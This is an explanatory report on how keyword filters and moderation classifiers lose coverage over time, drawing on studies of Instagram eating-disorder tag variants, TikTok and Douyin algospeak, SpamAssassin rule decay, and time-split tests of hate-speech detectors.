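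Stewart and colleagues also estimated a trend. Holding constant how long a user had been posting and would go on posting, the log-odds that a post contained a variant rose by 0.00529 a week, which raises the odds by about 32% a year. Nearly every post with a variant lacked an original, so the share of posts without one is close to the coverage of the 17-tag list. If coverage starts at 50%, the time it takes to reach 25% is

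ln 3 / 0.00529 ≈ 208 weeks

or about four years. That is slow for a community with a strong motive to evade, and the true drift after the ban may have been slower still, because the regression includes posts from before April 2012 and so absorbs part of the jump. It also mixes banned tags with warned ones, and the banned tags alone could have decayed faster. Still, the Instagram data fit a sudden loss followed by a gentle slope better than they fit rapid, continuous decay.

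Newcomers drove the trend. In their first ten weeks of posting, they used more variants than established members did, and then gradually returned to normal spellings. This is surprising because new users, who have not yet learned the substitutes, might be expected to bring coverage back up. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own. Some may also have been old members who opened new accounts after Instagram closed their previous ones.

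Instagram's own search probably helped newcomers learn the substitutes without a friend or message board. Munmun De Choudhury, another member of the team, told Georgia Tech that a search that had once returned only the intended word now produced dozens of similar tags that Instagram had not banned.

### Did the ban make things worse?

Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with variants of the banned tags received about 30% more likes and 15% more comments than posts with the original tags. They compared two kinds of post on a service that already had the ban, so the results cannot show how many people would have taken part without it, and they made no causal claim. Georgia Tech, however, announced the study under a headline that included "It Makes It Worse" and said that the new words drove up participation and support by as much as 30%.

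The members who used variants may simply have been the most active or popular ones. Stewart and colleagues tested this by comparing posts by the same user and adjusting for the number of tags on each post. With these controls, posts with a variant did not receive significantly more likes or comments. Likes rose slightly with edit distance, but the model explained only about 9% of the variation in likes. Most of the 30% therefore seems to reflect who was posting and how many tags they used.

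Chancellor and colleagues also found that the tags on posts with variants referred more often to self-harm and other distress. As with the earlier finding, the cause is unclear, since people in more distress may have been more willing to evade a ban.

Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) found some support for stricter moderation in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, which compared 2.6 million tweets, about 178,000 Reddit submissions and nearly 15,000 TikTok videos. Twitter, which moderated least, had tightly knit groups that glorified anorexia, while material on Reddit and TikTok leaned more towards recovery. But the method favors the stricter platforms. The team searched Twitter and TikTok with the same list of terms, so it would have missed TikTok users who had switched to coded terms not on the list. On Reddit, it sampled forums that were still open after Reddit had banned the worst ones.

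Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, judged Instagram's tag moderation "mostly successful" in restricting access. She then searched for people instead of tags, found 74 public accounts with relevant words in their names or profiles, and read 1,612 of their posts. Only 561 of those posts (35%) had any hashtag. For accounts like these, a list of every variant tag could have covered at most about a third of posts.

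Gerrard's figures for Tumblr suggest that users did not drop tags to escape Instagram's ban. Tumblr blocked no searches and showed only a message of support, which users could scroll past, yet just 218 of the 1,000 posts she read there had tags. Some people apparently don't bother with tags when their readers already follow them or the service recommends their posts. When Gerrard followed the tag for one disorder, Tumblr displayed its message of support alongside an automated message promising "all the best things" about the illness.

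### From coded text to coded images

Later work on TikTok shows that a tag's spelling is a poor guide to a video's content. People who promote eating disorders and people who support recovery both use altered tags. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) found ten coded tags among the 612 most common tags in a sample of videos about dieting, body image and eating disorders. Videos with the five most common coded tags often gave advice on recovery. TikTok had blocked searches for three of the ten and also for the ordinary recovery tag, which would give people in recovery a reason to misspell it. *Blurring the Boundaries* found that half of a sample of TikTok posts with recovery tags had features that could reinforce a disorder.

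New bans still produce new spellings. TikTok banned #SkinnyTok, a popular weight-loss tag, in 2025 after European regulators complained. Marie Claire reported that "Skniytok" quickly replaced it (*TikTok Banned SkinnyTok, But ‘Skniytok’ Quickly Took Its Place*). Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) reported that similar videos remained available.

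In short videos, users can do without the word altogether. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes a video that shows an empty bowl, with a slow song about wanting a perfect body, the word "breakfast" on the screen and one tag that usually means something harmless. Each part would pass a filter, and a moderator would have no reason to object to any of them alone, but members of the community understand the combination. A service can't ban the tag without also blocking people who use it in its usual sense, and a word list has nothing to match in the picture or the song.

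Their article proposes a dataset that experts and people familiar with the community would keep up to date, but does not measure how much material has moved from words to images. A smaller dataset by some of the same researchers gives an idea of the work involved. For Shaveet, Viranda and Choudhury's *EDTT*, the team retrieved 3,511 videos using 58 known terms and screened a random sample of them. To find videos without telltale text, the team also opened two new TikTok accounts, watched and liked relevant videos for a week, and then checked what the app recommended. Together, the two methods found 120 videos. TikTok had removed 26 of these before the analysis, so its moderation was catching some of this material by some means.

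Evasion explains only part of the shift. Websites that promoted eating disorders in the 1990s already relied on photographs, and an app built around video encourages people to communicate through pictures and sound whatever its rules are. Shaveet and colleagues also trace some of the newer imagery to the popularity of Korean pop music, and slang changes with fashion in a similar way.

One response is software that examines the whole video. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) describes BigTokDetect, a model that combines the picture, sound and on-screen text to find videos promoting an obsession with muscularity, many of which get past keyword filters. Such a model doesn't depend on correct spelling, but its training examples also go out of date. Shaveet and colleagues point out that Korean pop imagery was less common in this material before the early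 2020s, so a dataset from before then would contain little of it.

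## TikTok and Douyin: substitute words without a published list

Anyone could find out whether Instagram had banned a tag by searching for it. TikTok distributes most of its videos through a feed of recommendations, where creators fear a penalty they cannot observe directly, which they call a shadow ban. They believe that if a video contains certain words, the app recommends it to fewer people without telling the creator. TikTok publishes no list of such words and denies having one, but creators still avoid dozens of words.

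### Seven ways to replace a word

The word "algospeak" combines "algorithm" and "speak", and it had appeared in a Washington Post headline by April 2022, according to Language Log's *Algospeak*. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) lists seven techniques that TikTok creators use.

| Technique | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, symbols or emojis | big0ted | bigoted |
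| Changed sounds | seggs | sex |
| Familiar word parts in a new combination | unalive | kill |
| A different word | accountant | sex worker |
| Swapped first sounds | woke smeed | smoke weed |
| Respelling, or reading initials as a word | leg booty | LGBT |
| A word with similar rhythm and sounds | hydrophobic | homophobic |

Normalisation would turn "big0ted" back into "bigoted" but would not recover the other six. An operator would have to list each of those separately, and listing "accountant" would also block people discussing their taxes. Creators also face a trade-off between clear meaning and avoiding detection, which *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) examines.

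### How creators guess what TikTok penalises

In June and July 2022, Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about their use of algospeak. According to the summary in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), the creators mainly wanted to get past moderation they considered inconsistent and biased while still reaching their audience. The team found them by collecting 70 substitute words, searching TikTok for each and writing to 198 people who used them. Because everyone contacted already used algospeak, the interviews help explain why some creators use it, but not how common it is.

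Nine of the 19 had worked out their own rules by trial and error. Creators looked for a suspicious word in videos that TikTok had removed, and some copied what others avoided. One who posted pole-dancing videos had a video muted after naming a sex toy, and concluded that TikTok kept a "list of unapproved words". Another, who taught viewers about sexual assault, wrote the word "harassment" on a video, and TikTok removed the video for harassment. Her later videos stayed up when she masked part of the word.

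These experiences suggest that TikTok's software did react to some words, but a later video differs from an earlier one by more than one word. One creator came closer to a proper test by repeatedly posting a video about LGBTQ issues. The creator said TikTok suppressed it ten times and recommended it the eleventh time, when it contained a lot of algospeak. This could still have been luck, since most of the group also described the moderation as random. Another creator discussed abortion rights in plain words and was surprised that others thought TikTok was checking for such words.

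Most users assumed that TikTok scanned hashtags, captions and on-screen text. Those who thought it also analyzed audio sometimes whispered. Some added the words "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing, hoping to keep the software from classifying them as nudity. The phrase doesn't replace a banned word, but it spread in much the same way as the substitutes.

Many of the creators also thought that substitutes eventually stop working. They said that TikTok had started detecting "s3x", so people switched to "seggs", and a sex educator believed it now detected "seggs" too. Some considered a new word such as "unalive" safer than a respelling. If they were right, TikTok was updating its filter, because "s3x" would have kept evading a fixed list. But they were judging from what happened to their own videos.

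During the search for participants, TikTok returned no videos for three of the 70 substitutes, including "ouid", meaning "weed". It instead displayed a reminder of its rules or the number of a crisis line. TikTok's search therefore blocked particular strings in mid-2022, including some substitutes, as it later blocked #SkinnyTok. This does not show that the recommendation feed used the same list, or any list.

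### What the companies say

A YouTube spokesperson said in the BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words". Meta and TikTok also called the idea a myth. All three said they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published rules, and that they notify the user.

Creators have reasons to doubt this. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by users who were poor, disabled or LGBTQ. The company said this was a blunt measure against bullying, which it had since dropped. Meta openly reduced the reach of political posts between 2023 and 2025. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites a report that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ hashtags in more than eight languages. A company can also limit a subject without a word list, for instance with a classifier, and a creator whose video fails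 would not know the difference.

A substitute can become popular even if nobody is suppressing the original word. In August 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" there because they believed social media companies were hiding news of the protests. Adam Aleksic, a linguist who wrote a book about algospeak, told his followers there was no evidence of this and that TikTok generally allows coverage of protests. According to Aleksic, the coded videos did better than plain ones because viewers enjoyed being in on the secret and engaged with them more, and people took the videos' success as proof of censorship.

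Aleksic doesn't think every such list is imaginary. In an interview for Reuters' *Algospeak*, he said that TikTok suppresses the word "kill". The BBC article objects that if TikTok wanted to limit videos about murder, it would surely have suppressed "unalive" by now. The survival of such a famous substitute fits either the absence of a list or a list that nobody has updated, and an outsider looking only at the videos can't tell which is true.

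View counts are a poor guide too. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which users most commonly diagnosed their own shadow ban from a drop in engagement (44%). Another 42% checked from a second account. To test whether TikTok favored one side in three political disputes, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026, collecting 556,946 readings.

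When the researchers treated every hourly reading of a video as a separate observation, one side seemed to reach fewer people relative to its number of followers. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the sides did not really differ, was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But hourly readings of the same video are nearly the same observation repeated, and the gap disappeared when the researchers used one value per account. The side that had looked suppressed had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic. The audit rules out moderate or large differences in reach between the two sides' accounts, but it could not detect TikTok demoting single posts, as a word filter would.

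Creators can be acting sensibly even if most of their guesses are wrong. Suppose that writing "unalive" loses a creator 1% of a video's views, because some people find it confusing or silly, and that a penalty would take away 90%. The substitute is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.1% chance of averting a penalty. Few creators could rule out a risk that small from their own results, and those who always use the substitute never learn what would have happened without it.

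### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

Douyin is TikTok's counterpart in China, with the same parent company. Zhao measured how often Douyin creators replace words, using videos that most of them had also posted on YouTube, where data is easier to collect. The sample was 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that summarize film plots. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, usually with many more followers.

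Film recaps suit this kind of study because they contain a lot of crime and violence, and because the narrator usually says the ordinary word while the caption shows an altered one. Zhao did not transcribe the speech, so the counts come from the captions alone. Software read the captions off the video frames, and a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters. In one caption, 精灵 (jīnglíng, "elf") had become 精L. Zhao then checked each of the model's suggestions by hand, using the full caption or the video when the meaning was unclear, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

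About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Zhao also counted how often the dictionary's words appeared altered and unaltered.

| Topic | Altered uses | Unaltered uses | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
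| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.2% |
| Ghosts | 3,353 | 104,972 | 3.1% |
| Luxury | 1,898 | 65,250 | 2.8% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.7% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 140,017 | 2.4% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| State | 1,599 | 89,141 | 1.8% |
| Crime | 3,241 | 211,921 | 1.5% |
| Medical | 1,046 | 87,713 | 1.2% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2,783 | 243,936 | 1.1% |
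| All topics (calculated here) | 89,765 | 3,223,910 | 2.7% |

In total, creators altered 89,765 of 3,313,675 uses, or 2.7%, so a list of the original words would still match about 97%. For the banned Instagram tags, a list of the originals would have matched only 17% of posts, or 30% excluding the one tag that dominated the count.

The 2.7% is a lower bound on how often creators replaced these words. Zhao counted only replacements with Latin letters, which leaves out emojis, words that creators split up or omitted, and nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police. Zhao also preferred to miss an altered word rather than include a doubtful one. But even if creators had used three other substitutes for every one that Zhao found, the list would still match 90% of uses.

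The rates also show no sign of decay. Zhao compared them month by month for the most prominent topics and found no abrupt or consistent change. However, most of the YouTube channels dated only from 2024, and the sample ends that year, so the comparison could easily have missed slow decay, with a half-life of several years.

Advertisements offer a partial test of whether creators respond to real rules. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and Douyin enforces this rule on merchants. Creators altered fewer words in videos that carried an advertisement, by 1.3 percentage points after adjustment for caption length and audience size. Zhao had expected them to alter more, since they had more to lose. But they altered "most" and similar words more often in these videos, in 3.0% of uses compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on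 the same day. This is what one would expect if creators took more care over the rule that is actually in the law.

The evidence from advertisements is weak because only 498 videos had them. The same comparison also gives rates for the whole sample that don't match Zhao's main counts. For example, it gives 10.7% for poison and drugs, while the main counts give 4.2%.

### Two checkers and a denial

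Chinese creators can pay for tools that flag risky words in a script before they post it. Zhao tested two of these tools, Cizhua and Check51, on a random 5% of the caption text, with the altered words changed back. If creators and toolmakers both knew what Douyin penalises, the tools should have flagged roughly the same words creators had altered.

At least one of the two tools flagged 61 of the 171 altered words in the sample, or 36%. Together, they also produced 4,063 flags on words that creators had left unchanged, about 67 for each altered word they found. (A 5% sample should contain around 4,500 altered uses, so the 171 are probably distinct words.) The companies that sell the tools have an incentive to flag too much, because customers notice a missed word more than an unnecessary warning. The two tools often gave the same word different severity ratings.

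Douyin has said that many of the supposed bans do not exist. Zhao quotes Li Liang, a vice president of the company, as saying that the restrictions applied only to e-commerce. Creators often write 米 (mǐ, "rice") when they mean money, and Li called terms like this "just rumors being spread around" by unofficial guides to the platform. He said the company had debunked them before, but many people hadn't heard. In 2022 Douyin gave merchants examples of substitutes that it wanted them to stop using.

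Li had an interest in playing down censorship, and Chinese platforms do enforce keyword lists, some on government orders. But the denial fits the poor match between creators and checkers. Creators also left these alterations in the copies they posted on YouTube, though Zhao doesn't know whether YouTube penalises any of the words. Hughes and colleagues report that people also mask English words on Tumblr, which the paper says does not monitor text.

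### Why a count of substitutes does not measure decay

A substitute lowers a list's coverage only if the list contains the ordinary word but not the substitute. Many substitutes on TikTok and Douyin probably don't lower coverage, because creators are replacing words that were never banned. Others don't because the substitute is banned too. For example, TikTok's search already blocked "ouid", so typing it didn't evade the block.

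Suppose substitutes for a group of words rise from 5% to 20% of uses in a year. If an analyst assumes that a list contains all the ordinary words and none of the substitutes, its coverage has fallen from 95% to 80%, which implies a half-life of about four years. But if the platform has no such list, that half-life doesn't describe anything real. If a list exists but contains only a tenth of the words, the two percentages may be a poor measure of its coverage, because all the growth could have been in substitutes for the other nine-tenths.

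Counting substitutes can also understate the pressure on creators. Zhao's dictionary contains hardly any altered forms of Xi Jinping's name or of words for LGBTQ subjects, although Chinese users have coined many substitutes for his name elsewhere. Zhao suspects that creators expected severe censorship and avoided these subjects, but film recaps may also have little reason to mention the president. If Zhao is right, the topics with the strictest enforcement may produce the fewest substitutes, and an analyst who counted them would wrongly conclude that creators faced no pressure.

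Stewart and colleagues avoided much of this problem because they knew which tags Instagram had restricted and when, and could compare them with the same tags on Twitter. Nobody outside TikTok knows what its feed restricts or when each restriction began.

### What substitutes cost

Much of the burden falls on creators who discuss health, sex education or identity, because their ordinary vocabulary overlaps with what a filter might look for. Hughes and colleagues note that queer, disabled and Black creators invented many of TikTok's substitutes. One sex educator in the 2022 interviews said that TikTok had removed an anatomical diagram while explicit videos stayed up. The educator also altered anatomical terms in closed captions, so deaf viewers would not have seen the correct words. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* raises a similar concern about people with learning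 disabilities.

The uncertainty also affects the income of people who earn a living from their videos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares them to employees whose boss docks their pay for breaking hundreds of undisclosed rules, and calls algospeak an attempt to "please the algorithm". Some creators lose part of their audience by being careful. The comedian Alex Pearlman told the BBC that he started calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos, but that many viewers would not know who he meant.

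Substitutes also defeat filters that really exist. Some viewers block words such as "suicide" or "rape" from their own feeds because they find the subjects distressing, much as Usenet readers used kill files. Dash (2026) points out in *We are going to kill "unalive"* that these filters stop working when other people use misspellings and emojis to get past the platform. He has also heard people say "unalived" aloud, where there is no software to evade. Once a substitute becomes an ordinary word, people will keep using it even if the platform lifts its ban or never had one, and viewers will keep seeing those posts unless they add the substitute to their filters.

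## Spam and hate speech: how fast unchanged filters lose accuracy

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, publishes its rules and the date of every release, whereas nobody outside TikTok can date that platform's restrictions. Researchers have archives of spam going back to 1998, so they can run a filter from 2002 on mail from 2010 and count what it misses. Other researchers have run similar tests on classifiers that detect hate speech and abusive comments.

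### From keyword lists to scores

Around 2002, many spam filters still looked for keywords. eWeek reported that senders got past them with commas, spaces, exclamation marks and misspellings such as "V!agra". Operators could add each new spelling to the list, but they couldn't block ordinary words that are common in spam, such as "free", without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

SpamAssassin uses scores instead. It has hundreds of rules, most of them patterns to match against a message's text or its header, the technical information at the top. One rule matches four misspellings of "Viagra". Each matching rule adds points, and SpamAssassin treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5, so a weak sign can add a little to the score without deciding the outcome. A spammer who avoids one rule may still trigger others. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*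 found that the average spam message matched about nine rules.

Statistical filters learn their weights from mail that people have marked as spam or legitimate. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in the two groups and combines the counts into a probability that a message is spam. If "V!agra" occurs only in spam, the filter learns this from a few examples, and the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling would be. Nobody has to notice the new form and add it to a list, but people do have to keep supplying newly marked mail, because a filter that stops learning can't adapt to new spellings any more than an unchanged list can.

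### Which spam rules stopped matching

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) measured the monthly share of messages that matched each SpamAssassin rule in about three years of archived spam. By Irwin and Friedman's account of the study, 236 of the 495 rules (48%) detected a feature that disappeared or nearly disappeared from spam, and 64 (13%) detected one that was still common at the end of the period. Match rates for the other 195 (39%) fluctuated too much to fit either group.

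Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. They classified 51% of rules as extinct, 31% as persistent and 18% as complex. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own formulas. These also count a rule as extinct if it never matched anything, so the 51% includes some rules that had no coverage to lose.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) tracked what happened to each spam feature after SpamAssassin introduced a rule for it. They ran six releases of the filter, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The table shows some of the largest changes.

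| What the rule looks for | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid message number imitating Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

The features that disappeared were mostly mistakes or habits that spammers could change without losing anything. An invalid date doesn't help sell anything, and the spamming program's author could correct it once for all its users. Five of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list concern the name a computer gives when it connects to a mail server. Spammers increasingly sent mail through other people's hijacked computers, so they probably had less control over that name. Drug names may have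 persisted because customers need to know what is for sale, much as Napster's users needed recognizable song names. But the rule for drug names dates from 2009 and the archive ends in February 2010, so spammers had little time to react before the archive ended.

A feature can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the rule against it. HTML tricks, which use a message's formatting code to hide words from filters, began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin introduced rules against them in 2004. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to better detection, and Guerra and colleagues agreed, citing SpamAssassin's rules, but something else, perhaps another company's filter, must have started it.

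Some spam rules kept working even though anyone could read them. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a rule that detected an unusual format in the line separating the parts of an email. The rule matched 17% of the spam in a large collection and no legitimate mail. The share of spam it matched stayed about level from when it became public in May 2004 until its full release that September, then declined slowly, and was still substantial in May 2005.

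The SpamAssassin developer who wrote the post suspected that many spammers used pirated programs they could not update. Others may have cared more about getting past AOL's filters, which protected far more potential customers. The developer chose this rule to show that some rules last, so it is not typical. Still, it shows that a published list may decay slowly if people gain little by evading it.

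### A half-life for rules

Each new SpamAssassin release dropped rules that its developers no longer considered useful. The October 2002 release had 655 rules, and 308 of them were still there in July 2003. If the losses were steady, then

λ = ln(655 / 308) / 9 ≈ 0.084 a month

and the half-life of a rule was 0.693 / 0.084, or about eight months. The table repeats the calculation for later releases, using the counts and dates that Guerra and colleagues give.

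| Period | Rules at start | Rules kept | Half-life (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 to July 2003 | 655 | 308 | 8 months |
| July 2003 to June 2004 | 591 | 276 | 10 months |
| June 2004 to June 2005 | 463 | 341 | 27 months |
| June 2005 to January 2007 | 500 | 269 | 21 months |
| January 2007 to June 2009 | 636 | 383 | 40 months |

The dates are somewhat uncertain. jmason.ie puts the 2004 release in September instead of June, which would make the second half-life 13 months and the third 20. With either date, rules lasted longer in later years. The developers may have become better at writing them, or the weakest rules may already have been removed.

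These half-lives measure how fast developers discarded rules, not how fast the rules lost coverage. A developer may drop a rule because a better one replaces it, or keep one that hardly matches anything. The calculation also gives a rule that matches 10% of spam the same weight as one that matches 0.01%.

Discarding old filter rules can let old kinds of spam return. Guerra and colleagues found that the January 2007 release was very good at detecting a kind of spam that was common in 2006 and then became much rarer. By 2010, spam that this release detected best was increasing again. They suggest that spammers had noticed the newest release was worse at catching it. An operator who deletes a banned word because nobody uses it anymore takes the same risk.

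### Old filters on later spam

To see how much spam an old filter would miss, Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. They used only rules that examine the message itself, because lists of known spamming computers had changed over the years and old copies were not always available.

The largest group, 41% of the archive, was "classical" spam, which probably mentions words such as "Viagra" without disguise. The 2002 release caught 57% of it, and the 2009 release caught 97%. Another 36% of the archive was a newer kind of spam that became the most common around 2004. The 2002 release caught 7% of it, while the 2007 and 2009 releases caught at least 99%.

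When all four groups are weighted by size, the 2002 release caught about 30% of the archive and the 2009 release about 87%. Decay explains only part of that difference. The 2002 release missed over two-fifths of even the classical spam, much of which was already circulating when the release came out, so it had large gaps from the start. The developers of the 2009 release had also already seen most of these kinds of spam before they wrote it.

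The same figures allow a rough half-life for coverage. In 2010 about 20% of spam was classical and nearly 50% was of the newer kind, which leaves about 30% for the other two groups. The 2002 release caught about 18% of those. If it caught the same proportion of each group in every year, its coverage in 2010 was

0.20 × 57% + 0.50 × 7% + 0.30 × 18% ≈ 20%

On the same assumption, its coverage in October 2002 was at most 57%, the figure if all spam had then been classical. A fall from 57% to 20% in a little over seven years gives

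λ = ln(0.57 / 0.20) / 7.3 ≈ 0.14 a year

and a half-life of about five years. If coverage started lower, the half-life was longer. The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction, because the release may have caught more classical spam in 2002 than it did later.

Five years is far longer than the eight months that half of the 2002 rules lasted. One reason is that most messages match several rules, so a filter can lose many of its rules before it starts missing much spam. Another is that spammers don't all change at the same time. Guerra and colleagues found spam from several generations in every year, some of it probably from people using old software.

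Decay appears much faster in one of their results, which ranks the six releases by how many rules each matched in a message. The January 2007 release ranked first for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. It might still have caught the messages where it lost first place, for example if it matched six rules and the 2009 release matched seven.

A small 2004 study by Sullivan, summarized by Guerra and colleagues, is also consistent with slow change. Sullivan reduced the features of 2,500 spam messages to two combined measures. The one that stayed stable over time held 70% of the information, and the one that changed held 16%. A regularly updated filter may not lose any effectiveness. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project, found no substantial change in SpamAssassin's effectiveness over two years in which both the filter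 and the spam evolved.

### Testing a detector on later comments

Researchers often test a detector by splitting messages at random into two parts, training it on one and testing it on the other. Both parts come from the same weeks and mention the same people and events, which makes the test too easy. In a time-split test, researchers train the detector on messages up to a certain date and test it only on later ones, which matches how it would be used in practice.

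Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, compared the two methods on 256,173 reader comments from a large German newspaper, whose moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. They trained one detector on comments from November 2018 to the start of November 2019, and another on an equal number drawn from the whole period up to June 2020. They tested both on comments from the last eight months that neither had been trained on.

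The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are abusive) and recall (the share of abusive messages that the detector flags). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a detector scores well only if both are high. The figures below appear to be averages of the F1 scores for abusive and acceptable comments.

| Month tested | F1, trained on earlier comments | F1, trained on the whole period | Difference |
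|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The detector trained on earlier comments lost 0.182 in seven months, or 0.026 a month. The other detector lost 0.121. Out-of-date training clearly explains the difference, which is about a third of the first detector's loss. It may explain more, since two-thirds of the other detector's training comments also came from before the test period. Later comments may also have been harder to judge.

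The gap between the detectors nearly tripled from February to March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began to dominate the news. In March and April, "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments. Other new words included "Lockdown" and "Maskenpflicht" (a requirement to wear masks). The detectors were limited to the 3,000 most common words and word pairs, so one trained before the pandemic could not use these new words.

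Another experiment points to new words as a cause. Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a detector on each and tested it on the others. Detectors lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. Later comments still mention old topics, so training on them covers the older words, but early comments contain no words for events that haven't happened yet.

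Few of the new words were insults, although "Nazisau" ("Nazi pig") appeared 51 times in January and February 2020. Blocklists depend less on the topic, because a list that contains "idiot" catches the word whether the argument is about refugees or masks. Such a list would have missed "Nazisau", but the arrival of "corona" alone would not have reduced its coverage.

### When the score falls but coverage doesn't

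In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) tested two detectors for *Contro l'odio*, a website that maps hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. One was AlBERTo, a language model trained on Italian tweets, and the other was an older, simpler kind of classifier. They trained both detectors on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. The table shows AlBERTo's results.

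| Month tested | Hateful tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.557 |
| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.399 | 0.691 | 0.503 |
| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.348 | 0.641 | 0.448 |
| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.331 | 0.703 | 0.445 |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.258 | 0.629 | 0.360 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.218 | 0.707 | 0.330 |

AlBERTo's F1 fell by 0.227 in five months, or about 0.045 a month, and the simpler classifier's fell by 0.284. Justen and colleagues wrote that such a loss would severely limit the detectors' practical use. But AlBERTo's recall, the share of hateful tweets it caught, rose from 0.535 to 0.707. Recall is the closest equivalent of a blocklist's coverage.

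Precision fell mainly because there was less hate speech to find. AlBERTo flagged about 580 tweets in September and 560 in February, but the number of hateful tweets in the sample dropped from about 650 to 170. The share of non-hateful tweets it wrongly flagged rose only from about 17% to 24%. If February's sample had contained as much hate speech as September's, AlBERTo's February error rates would have given a precision of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.64, better than its F1 in September. The same calculation gives the simpler classifier an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.54 in September. The F1 figures are therefore poor evidence that either detector got worse at finding hate speech.

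Florio and colleagues suspect that the people labelling the tweets became less consistent, because their guidelines used examples from earlier years. If the labellers overlooked new kinds of hate speech, the detectors' measured recall would be too high.

Fawcett (2003) argues in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that the proportion of spam in email changes significantly over time, so a spam filter's precision can change even if its error rates do not.

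Training on recent tweets reduced false positives. Florio and colleagues trained a version of AlBERTo on all the monthly samples from September to January. It scored 0.429 on February's tweets, compared with 0.330 for the fixed version, and wrongly flagged roughly 170 tweets instead of 440. But it caught only 54% of the hateful tweets, compared with 71% for the fixed version, so an operator who cared most about catching hate speech might have preferred the fixed version.

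To find out what had changed, Florio and colleagues looked for words that were much more common in each month's tweets than in the training data. Most came from the news. In January, for example, "sea" and "47" ranked high because Italy was refusing to let the rescue ship *Sea-Watch* into its ports. The researchers also listed the words most typical of hateful tweets in each month. Some of these changed with the news too, but "feccia" (scum) and "ladri" (thieves) each appeared in three of the six lists. A blocklist could have kept matching words like these, though blocking "ladri" would also have removed ordinary crime reports.

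Spammers earn money by getting past filters, but the people in these two studies had little reason to evade the detectors. *Contro l'odio* only monitored tweets, and the German newspaper's human moderators checked every comment before publication. The changes therefore resemble those a blocklist would face if nobody tried to evade it. The detectors were also much smaller than current language models and were trained on far less text, so their monthly losses may be a poor guide to a modern classifier's.

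### Area under time

Malware researchers have a standard way to summarize such tests. Some detectors for harmful Android apps had published F1 scores as high as 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two mistakes often inflated these scores. Researchers had trained detectors on apps from after the test period, or had tested them on an unrealistic proportion of harmful apps. The same sensitivity to proportions lowered AlBERTo's score. Pendlebury and colleagues then evaluated three detectors under realistic conditions on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

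Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the line on a graph of a detector's score in each test period. For scores f₁ to fₙ in n equally spaced periods,

AUT = (f₁/2 + f₂ + … + fₙ₋₁ + fₙ/2) / (n − 1)

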